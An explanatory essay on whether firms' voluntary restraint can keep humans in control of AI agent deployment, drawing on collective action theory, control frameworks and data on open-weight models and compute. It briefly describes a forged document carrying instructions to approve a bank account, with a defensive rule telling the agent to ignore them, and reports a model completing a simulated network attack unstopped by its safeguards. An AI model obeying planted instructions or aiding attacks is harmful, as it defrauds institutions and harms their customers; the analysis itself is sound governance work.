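# Collective control over AI deployment: can firms' own choices keep humans in charge when many actors run powerful agents?

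## AI agents, the firms that build and run them, and the problem of collective action

Collective control over AI deployment is a problem in AI governance, the field concerned with how societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many companies, governments and individuals can run powerful AI systems, and each decides separately what to let those systems do, so even a careful company controls only its own. The problem is whether a society can still choose, as a whole, what part AI plays in it. The debate draws on the theory of collective action, a branch of economics and political science about groups whose members would all gain from acting together but may each have a reason not to.

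### An agent at work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, spending money or sending messages. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on a definition. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, defined an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to act. A tool is software that the system can call, such as a database search or a command that sends an email.

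Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text. The model writes the next step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes another step. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, repeated until the task is complete.

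Opening a bank account for a company is a task of this kind. Banks must establish who their customers are before accepting them, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). *Agents for financial services* presents ten agent templates from Anthropic, one of which does part of this work. Suppose a small trading company applies and sends a folder of scanned documents. Following Anthropic's instructions, the agent first lists every document by type: the certificate of incorporation, passports, a declaration of who ultimately owns the company, and a utility bill no more than three months old. It enters the relevant facts in a structured record. A screening service then returns any match with sanctions lists, damaging press reports or lists of "politically exposed persons" (holders of public office and people close to them).

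The agent then calculates a risk rating from the bank's own scoring grid. According to a copy of the instructions on skills.sh, a directory of such files, extra layers of ownership raise the rating, a confirmed politically exposed person makes it high, and any sanctions match triggers an escalation. The instructions also require the agent to treat the applicant's papers as untrusted and follow no instructions in them, because a language model receives both instructions and data as text, so a forged document could contain a sentence directing it to approve the account. Finally, the agent groups the cases that need a decision and sends them to the bank's compliance staff.

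Older software could do much of this. Goldman Sachs built similar agents with Anthropic. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, explained in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that the bank wanted them for cases that fall outside the rules, such as an identity card that is about to expire or an applicant's spouse who owns part of the same company and needs a separate check. Argenti called these "micro decisions within boundaries".

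### More authority and less

An agent's boundaries are separate from its abilities, and IMDA divides those boundaries into two parts. The agent's action-space is the range of things it may do, including whether it can only read the bank's files or also change them, and whether it can reach systems outside the bank. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide when and how to act, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often it must check with a person. Giving an agent more authority can mean expanding either one.

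Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever its capability. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools and request, at five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the account-opening case, a compliance officer acting as operator would work through the folder and call on the agent for help with particular pages. As approver, the officer would hear from the agent only when it got stuck or reached a step that needed a signature. As observer, the officer could only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

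Firms already set these levels task by task. Dayos, a Singapore company, lets its agent for internal IT requests reset passwords alone, requires a person to approve fixes that are only partly reversible, and bars the agent from changing anyone's access permissions, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. OpenAI's demonstration agent for money-laundering investigations is more tightly restricted. Its tools are read-only, ordinary code checks the model's claims, and a qualified person decides whether drafting of a report may begin.

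People tend to loosen the limits on agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so some of the change reflects a different style of supervision rather than a loss of interest in it. Default settings also affect how much authority users grant. At the time of that study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. In newer versions, the usual default is a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. A user who never opens the settings therefore grants more authority than before.

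### Who decides what

Four kinds of actor shape what the bank's agent does. A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. A seller packages a model into a product and sells access to it. A deployer is an organisation or person that puts a model or agent to use and sets its permissions, whoever trained it. The state makes rules for the other three.

One firm can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and sells it directly to very large institutions. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and Citi among those using it. Smaller banks often buy from an intermediary. FIS, whose systems move money for thousands of financial institutions, is building an anti-money-laundering agent with Anthropic. On Anthropic's page, FIS tells its clients that they will not need to build the infrastructure themselves.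 Here the developer, the seller and the deployer are three different companies. Suppose a mid-sized bank buys its account-opening agent in the same way.

The developer decides how to train the model, which requests it should refuse, whom to supply and on what terms, but it sees little of what happens afterwards. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link the separate requests from an outside customer's agent into one session, and that a person may be reviewing the agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. The developer also cannot force a bank to remain a customer. In American Banker, Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised banks to design their systems so that they can swap one model for another.

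A developer gives up still more control when it releases an open-weight model, which means publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. The developer can no longer withdraw the model from a user it distrusts. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) note that running such a model well takes considerable computing power and expertise, so these still limit who can use it.

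The seller chooses the product's connections to other software, default settings and controls. Anthropic's hosted version of the bank templates, for example, includes separate permissions for each tool and a log of every action. A seller can build in a step that requires a person's approval, but it cannot control whether that person reads the file before clicking.

That depends on the bank, which as deployer writes the scoring grid, decides which cases stop for human review, and controls whether staff have enough time to review them. It can also decline to use an agent at all. It cannot retrain a proprietary model it rents, or prevent the outages, price rises and changes in the model's behaviour that Bandyopadhyay lists as risks of relying on one supplier. The bank is still responsible, since regulators hold, in his words, that "adopting AI does not transfer accountability". *Separating Capability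 from Permission* (2026) grades agents by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for them. At its highest grade, people only set policies, and a failure points to a gap in governance rather than an error in a task.

Only the state can bind every bank in its territory at once. It could require a person to sign off each new account, or forbid agents from opening accounts. But it cannot configure each bank's software, and its rules generally stop applying at the border. Many governments, including Singapore's, have preferred guidance to binding rules. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the May 2026 update to Singapore's framework distinguishes the responsibilities of platform providers from those of the firms that build systems and applications on the platforms. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft,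 attributes most states' caution to fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. If that is right, governments watch one another much as competing firms do.

### Collective action

Our bank can choose to have people check every account its agent proposes to open, but it cannot make its rivals do the same, and their choices affect it. A fraudster who gets an account at a careless bank can use it to receive money stolen from customers of a careful one.

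In a hypothetical example, ten banks of equal size each decide whether to pay 3 for human checks. Each bank that checks reduces fraud losses by 1 at every bank, including itself. If all ten check, each gains 10 and pays 3, which leaves it 7 better off than if none did. But if one bank stops checking while the other nine continue, it saves 3 and loses only 1, so it ends up with 9 instead of 7.

An externality is a cost or benefit that someone's action has for other people. In this example, nine tenths of the benefit of each bank's checks goes to other banks. A dominant strategy is the choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. Dropping the checks is dominant because it leaves a bank 2 better off whether all nine other banks check or none do. Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for, as the bank with 9 does.

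The American economist Mancur Olson made this reasoning famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people in a large group generally will not organise to pursue a common interest unless something compels them or rewards them separately for taking part. Political scientists of the time had often assumed that they would. A trade union's wage rise goes to every worker in the plant, including those who paid no dues, which is why unions pressed for compulsory membership. Small groups do better, and so do groups with one dominant member. A bank so large that it recovered more than 3 of the 10 units by itself would pay for checks even if nobody else did. It also helps if providers can restrict a benefit to those who pay, which *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) calls excludability. Protection from other banks' fraudsters cannot be restricted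 in this way.

In a 1973 essay, the American economist Thomas Schelling discussed ice hockey players who went without helmets. A player who wore one alone gave up a slight advantage and risked looking timid, so most played without one, though many might have voted for a rule requiring helmets for everyone. People's individual choices are therefore weak evidence of what they would choose collectively. Likewise, the fact that all firms are handing work to agents does not show that any of them prefers a world in which all do.

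Some collective action problems are harder than others. Suppose there are two banks, A and B. Each can hold back, keeping human review of its agent's decisions, or delegate, handing the decisions over with less review. Each cell gives A's result, then B's, and higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B delegates |
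|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by delegating, perhaps because quicker service wins over B's customers. If B delegates, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by delegating. Delegating is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and by the same reasoning for B. If both delegate, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

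Now suppose that when only one bank delegates, it also attracts all the fraudsters its rival turns away, so its result falls from 4 to 2. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
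| A delegates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A's best choice is to hold back if B holds back and to delegate if B delegates. Both of these outcomes are stable, but the first is good for both and the second is poor. Which one occurs depends on what A and B expect of each other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back then gives A 3*p* on average, and delegating gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* exceeds one half. Anything that raises *p* above one half, such as a public promise, an outside inspection or a record of past conduct, can be enough to lead A to hold back.

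In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence does not change A's best choice. Delegating gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the 3*p* from holding back. A therefore has a reason to delegate even if it is certain that B will hold back. To change this, something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for delegating would make holding back the better choice whatever B does. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because a bank that delegates today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. This works only if each can see what the other did, and it becomes harder as the number of players grows.

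De Neufville similarly distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and common interests mostly align, from competitive situations, where they diverge. Much of the literature he reviews concerns one kind of competition, races to build advanced AI such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Whether firms that deploy agents face a coordination problem or a competitive situation is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between industries. Assurances among firms could be enough to solve a coordination problem, but in a competitive situation someone must change what the firms stand to gain.

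Can voluntary restraint by some firms, governments and individuals keep people in control of how a society uses AI when many others can also run powerful agents? If not, what kinds of collective action could?

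## What it means for a society to control how AI is used

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of such states, that someone desires. This differs from the usual approach in writing on AI risk, where "loss of control" means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Under the paper's definition, a society could control its use of AI without directly commanding every system, much as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep. Even if the society did command every system, it could still fail to get what it wants.

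### Setting goals and achieving them

People do not control an outcome they cannot reliably bring about, such as travelling faster than light or winning a lottery without cheating. They also do not control one that happens whatever they do, such as the sunrise. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context. An engineer can require a machine to run 95% of the time, but there is no comparable figure for achieving a policy that voters like. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a society controls its use of AI.

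The framework separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. The entity and the system can overlap. For example, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the Moon and was also part of the system that achieved it, the Apollo programme, which required up to 400,000 workers at its height.

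Chin and colleagues define an entity as being in control of a goal if the goal is plausible and the entity has at least one system available that can reliably achieve it. Control therefore varies from goal to goal. A government might be able to limit fraud by AI agents but not the number of jobs they replace. Control also varies with the level of the goal. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without steering its drivers' trucks. Asking whether "we" control AI therefore leaves out who "we" are and what we are trying to achieve.

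### Four requirements

Suppose a country wants any honest small company to be able to open a bank account within two weeks, even though banks now leave most of the paperwork to AI agents. Chin and colleagues list four things an entity needs to be in control.

The country must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being useful. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals on the subject that divides it. Resetting matters because a small change of plan can save a larger aim. A traveller stuck in traffic can keep most of a holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose all of it by insisting on the original one. If fraudsters learned to exploit the two-week limit, the country would have to be able to lengthen it.

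It also needs a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the banks' case, this means finding out how many honest applicants they refuse, judging whether the number is too high, and changing the banks' behaviour if it is. Each step can fail. A government that counted refusals from agents' logs would overlook owners who gave up before applying. A decision-maker with too many options and too little time may decide nothing. An intervention can be correct but late, as when a patient gets the right antibiotic after an infection has spread.

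A working loop is little use unless it has enough capacity to deal with disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), called this "requisite variety" in 1956. A heater that keeps a room warm in mild weather may be too weak for a blizzard. Large numbers can also overwhelm a system. An office that easily answers one request for information may miss its legal deadline when 1,000 arrive at once.

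AI can add to the disturbances a society has to handle, for example by swamping courts with fake evidence. It can also reduce the capacity to handle them when it replaces people. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for staff. Service in unusual cases then got worse, and the chief executive promised to rehire people.

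Finally, the goals of the parts must be compatible enough with the goal of the whole. A driver who steals the cargo achieves his own goal at the delivery company's expense. Two managers can also undermine each other's work if one dismisses staff to cut costs while the other hires to raise output. A badly chosen performance measure can create the same kind of conflict. Wells Fargo, an American bank, was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for opening more accounts per customer that they opened fake ones. A country that judged its banks only by the number of accounts opened within two weeks could expect fake accounts too.

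These requirements can conflict because tighter alignment usually means more rules, which leave the parts less room to respond to the unexpected. If the country dictated every bank's entire scoring grid, the agents would be easier to direct but would probably handle unusual applicants worse.

### Groups and humanity as a whole

Chin and colleagues apply the framework to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. A coordinated group consists of people or smaller groups with their own goals, and can be anything from a small firm to a state or the international system. Such a group can lose control through AI it has chosen to use, and the loss can begin when it sets its goals. AI tools for strategic planning tend to favour what is easy to measure over short periods, such as revenue growth and market share. An organisation that adopts their recommendations may drift from its values without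 ever making a clearly wrong decision. Chin and colleagues suggest that groups let AI set mainly low-level goals, which people can check quickly, and use it only as an adviser on strategy.

Humanity differs from such groups in more than size. It has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, and its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and many institutions. It can therefore lose control gradually, as people and organisations at every level hand over decisions to AI for reasons that make sense locally. Other researchers call this process "gradual disempowerment".

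Chin and colleagues also argue that humanity has been resilient because its institutions are varied, and different institutions rarely fail for the same reason at the same time. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had an estimated 88% of the market for large language models sold to businesses through programming interfaces. If many institutions rely on the same few models to make decisions, they could all make the same mistakes.

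Humanity has nevertheless managed to control some things. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and countries carried out the bans. The layer then gradually began to recover. This control loop had all three steps, even without a world government to run it. The case is evidence that countries can build a loop for one particular goal, but weaker evidence that they can do so for AI agents, which have far more uses than CFCs had and whose harms are harder to measure.

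The framework treats other actors mostly as part of the environment, and Chin and colleagues leave strategic interaction among actors to further work. We can therefore use it to identify what a society in control would have, but not to explain how rivals with conflicting interests could become an entity that sets goals. Philosophers have studied part of that problem under the name of group agency.

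### Collective agency

An agent in the philosophical sense need not involve AI. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), List defines an agent as a system with beliefs about its environment, goals, and a capacity to act on those goals in line with its beliefs. A group agent is a collection of people organised so that their contributions give the group all of these. Courts, companies and states can be group agents, but the people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment are not one. List developed this account with the philosopher Philip Pettit.

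To control how AI is used, a society needs a lasting way to make decisions together, not just a single joint action. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly, but nothing about the group determines what it would do if there were a life raft, or if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A club or company, by contrast, has standing procedures for making new plans as circumstances change. If all the banks in a country agreed one day to withdraw a faulty agent, they would resemble the people on the beach, because they would still have no way to decide together about its replacement.

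In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat group agency, too, as a matter of degree. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, decision-making and learning from results, and note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. A society might thus be good at making decisions about AI but poor at learning from them.

Forming a common view is harder than counting votes. Pettit illustrates this with the "discursive dilemma", in which the majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether agents refuse many honest companies, whether a new rule would reduce the refusals, and whether both are true.

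| | Agents refuse many honest companies | A rule would reduce refusals | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No member contradicts herself, yet the committee as a whole accepts each statement and denies that both are true. It cannot act sensibly on those views. Similar trouble can arise under nearly any procedure that settles each issue solely from members' opinions on that issue. Pettit proposes that the group check each new vote against earlier ones and, when they conflict, discuss which to give up. The committee must then adopt at least one position that a majority of its members rejected. People therefore have to construct a common decision, since their separate opinions may not add up to one.

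A group with an established way of speaking for itself can also make commitments. Once it announces an intention in that way, it cannot later excuse itself by saying it was mistaken about what it intended. It can also pledge not to change its mind, perhaps on condition that others take matching action. A scattered public cannot make such a pledge because it has no established way to speak for itself.

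Collective agency, applied to AI, is a society's capacity to decide together how AI is built and used, carry out that decision and revise it. A society needs this capacity to control AI in Chin and colleagues' sense, but the capacity alone is not enough. For example, a country could agree to ban agents from opening bank accounts, enforce the ban at every domestic bank and still miss its goal because customers moved to banks abroad.

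### Four test cases

Suppose a person at every bank reviews each refusal that the bank's agent proposes. Each reviewer sees a new company with little history on file and reasonably confirms the refusal. As a result, such companies can't get an account at any bank. Every agent has human oversight and each bank controls its own risk, but the country doesn't control whether its goal is met, because nobody sees all the refusals together and nobody who did could change the total. A single bank could accept more of these companies, but it would then attract the riskiest applicants whom the others had turned away. A regulator could both see the total and change it if it collected figures from all the banks and had the power to require them to offer a basic account.

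Interactions between automated systems have already produced results that nobody wanted. Chin and colleagues cite two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing systems reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Review of a single system can also be weaker than it looks. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of a 1980 massacre of civilians in Gwangju, with an offensive slogan that an AI tool had reportedly generated. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

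In the next case, the state can switch off every agent in the banking system. But the banks have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, so stopping the agents would halt much ordinary business, and no minister dares to do it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). Control depends on effective variety. For example, in 2014 the Swiss air force had aircraft but operated only in business hours, so it had to call on France and Italy for an incident outside those hours.

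A power can have an effect without being used, however. International regulators sort the world's most important banks into five categories with rising capital requirements, and they keep the top category empty to deter banks from growing into it. This can work as long as banks expect regulators to apply the requirement. Likewise, the state with the off switch is in control only if it would use the switch in the circumstances it was built for, which depends partly on whether people could still do the agents' work.

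Suppose that one company runs every powerful agent in the country and uses them wisely for everyone's benefit. People get what they want, and small companies get their bank accounts. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the company is in control because it sets the goals and reliably achieves them. Its customers do not set the goals, so they would be in control only if they could make the company change course when they wanted something else. Even if the company consulted them and followed their wishes for years, they would still depend on its willingness to continue.

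The theory of group agents gives a less clear answer here. Pettit requires only that members knowingly play their part in the group, which they may do because every alternative is worse. A society that obeys a monopolist might therefore count as a group agent, although Pettit notes that one could equally describe such a group as a single dictator with unusual power. List states explicitly that the bare definition of agency does not settle any question of moral status. The definition must also require that members have some effective means of changing the common decision if collective agency is to belong to the society rather than its ruler. Elections provide such a means, because voters can remove a government whose goals depart from their own. Worries about concentrated power often start from the fact that governments can weaken this means, for example by restricting speech, and so strengthen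 their own control at the public's expense.

The last case is real. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults hold that view, and only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. This does not seem to be a passing reaction, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall figure at 63% in February.

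List would call this an aggregate attitude, a summary of what individuals think. The people in a poll do not form an agent, and their combined opinion affects what happens only if someone acts on it or an institution gives it a role. Publishing the results can sometimes help by showing people how many others share their view. In China, associations of parents helped to end footbinding by publicly pledging not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Those parents could make the change themselves once they knew that others would join them. People who think AI is developing too fast have no comparable step that they can take themselves.

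The United States can make binding decisions through legislation, and elections give the public some influence over it. But nothing obliges Congress to turn this opinion into law, and a vote for a candidate covers many other issues. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Those in a position to act also disagreed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted one out of concern that China would gain an advantage.

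The public is also divided about who should decide. In an earlier Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. "Too fast" is also too vague to be a goal, because it leaves open how much slower development should be and how to slow it. It also concerns the development of AI rather than what deployers may let agents do. The polls give a society some of the sensing that control requires, but not a common decision, let alone the means to carry one out.

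### The argument

The argument that firms cannot preserve human control through separate choices has four premises. Restraint here means a firm's choice to delegate, release or develop less than would best serve its short-run interest.

1. Many actors can run powerful agents.
2. Those who delegate more gain on those who delegate less.
3. The costs of delegation fall largely on others.
4. One firm's restraint does not change what the rest do.

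Therefore, firms' separate choices will not preserve human control, and a society that wants to keep it needs a common decision.

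## How many actors can run powerful agents, and how many of them must be careful

The first premise is that many actors can run powerful agents. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether a person or organisation has an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run.

Nearly anyone can have an agent. OpenAI alone has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Companies can also pay to connect their software to a developer's model, so they need neither chips nor engineers who can run a model. The developer can monitor or ban these customers, but it permanently loses that power once it publishes a model's weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The number of actors that can run a powerful agent without anyone's permission therefore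 depends mainly on how good open-weight models are.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months since January.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found somewhat longer lags. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the leading American ones. On computer security tasks, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from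 six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on such tasks at six to seven months by October 2026.

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, sometimes without meaning to. For example, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 87% on a public set of programming problems, but at 42% and 61% on a set it keeps private.

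The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in tests of building web pages. It did much worse in the cyberattack tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

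However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result is evidence about small, poorly protected businesses rather than banks or power stations. AISI also cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

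Followers can catch up through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves part of the work of discovering how to produce such answers. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. That averages about 670 conversations per account, which a busy human user might also reach, so volume alone would not necessarily expose a copier. Selling wide access to a frontier model therefore also helps rivals build substitutes for it.

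It is unclear how many months distillation saves, and it probably helps more with some skills than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this unevenness explains Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. Distillation can train a model only on the answers its source gives, and American developers block many requests related to cyberattacks.

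### What it costs to run one

Downloading an open-weight model is free, but the largest do not fit on an ordinary computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes of memory in a compressed format that uses half a byte for each, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It would need about 1,400 gigabytes in the same format. Most users therefore rent someone else's machines. Those who insist on using their own can wait for smaller models to improve, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

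Renting access to a model is cheap. An attempt at the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that an attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek attempt was one of the weaker ones. Open-weight models do not always cost less than closed ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, across seven benchmarks.

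Such differences may matter less than when an actor tries to use an agent, because prices are falling fast. The cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $80 in a year. An actor who cannot afford a dangerous use of an agent now may be able to afford it later.

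### Who has the computing power

Running many agents at once takes far more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to estimate how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of sessions each chip could run. By their estimate, the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The estimates are of capacity, and nobody knows whether there will be enough work for so many agents.

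According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's ability to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

A few companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to another Epoch AI estimate, partly because American export rules limit which chips they can buy. But a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't need enough chips to serve all its users, because they can run the model on American hardware.

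Owning computing power also differs from using it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The world total was around 20 million by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so other users had access to much of the rest.

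An outsider with a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips could run about 300 agents with long task histories or 12,000 with short ones, if each agent writes 35 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. This is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimate that 3.4 million such chips could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. Output is lowest when the model must process a long document or task history, as agents often must.

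So ten thousand agents would need between one rack and a few dozen. At Moonshot's price of $4 per million tokens written, they would cost about $5,000 an hour, plus charges for the text they read. Most individuals could not pay that for long, but a mid-sized company, a government agency or a well-funded criminal group could. Ten million agents with long histories would occupy 70% of the 3.4 million chips. Only the largest cloud companies and their biggest customers could arrange that much capacity.

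Many actors can therefore run one capable agent, or even thousands, if they use models several months behind the frontier. Few can run millions of agents or the very best models. Whether that is enough to defeat voluntary restraint depends on how many agents a given harm requires, which ranges from one to a great many.

### Weakest links, sums and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways individual efforts can combine into a public good, a benefit that everyone in a group shares. He imagined a round island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along his own coast. Flood protection there is a weakest-link good because the sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful citizen determines how safe the whole island is. For a sum good, such as clean air, everyone's efforts add up. For a best-shot good, only the greatest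 effort counts, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough to save a city.

Suppose four firms put 9, 9, 9 and 2 units of effort into safety. The table shows how much protection society gets under each rule, and how that changes if one of the careful firms tries harder or stops trying.

| Efforts | Weakest link | Sum | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 2 | 2 | 29 | 9 |
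| 12, 9, 9, 2 | 2 | 32 | 12 |
| 0, 9, 9, 2 | 0 | 20 | 9 |

Preventing a catastrophic attack is close to a weakest-link good. If an attack requires only one capable agent and one person who misuses it or fails to guard it, everyone else's restraint will not prevent it.

Suppose that each actor independently has a 5% chance of acting recklessly. The chance that all *n* actors are careful is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 5 actors this is 23%, and with 100 it is 99%. To bring the risk for 100 actors down to 5%, each would have to reduce its chance of recklessness to about one in 2,000.

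Independence here means that one actor's recklessness doesn't change the probability that the others are reckless. Real firms share suppliers, regulators and commercial pressures, so their lapses probably coincide to some extent. If all actors were reckless in exactly the same circumstances, the chance that at least one is reckless would stay at 5% however many there were, but they would all be reckless at once. The example also treats every reckless act as equally dangerous, when most would do little damage.

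At first, only a handful of developers may have a dangerous new ability, but some months later, once open-weight models catch up, anyone who can rent a few chips may have it too. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare.

Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful that people would provide weakest-link goods voluntarily. A citizen of Anarchia who neglects his dike floods his own land too, so he has a reason to match his neighbours' efforts, much as in a stag hunt. But this assumes that everyone wants to prevent the flood and understands the danger. With AI agents, an attacker may want to cause harm, and a careless user may not know the risk exists.

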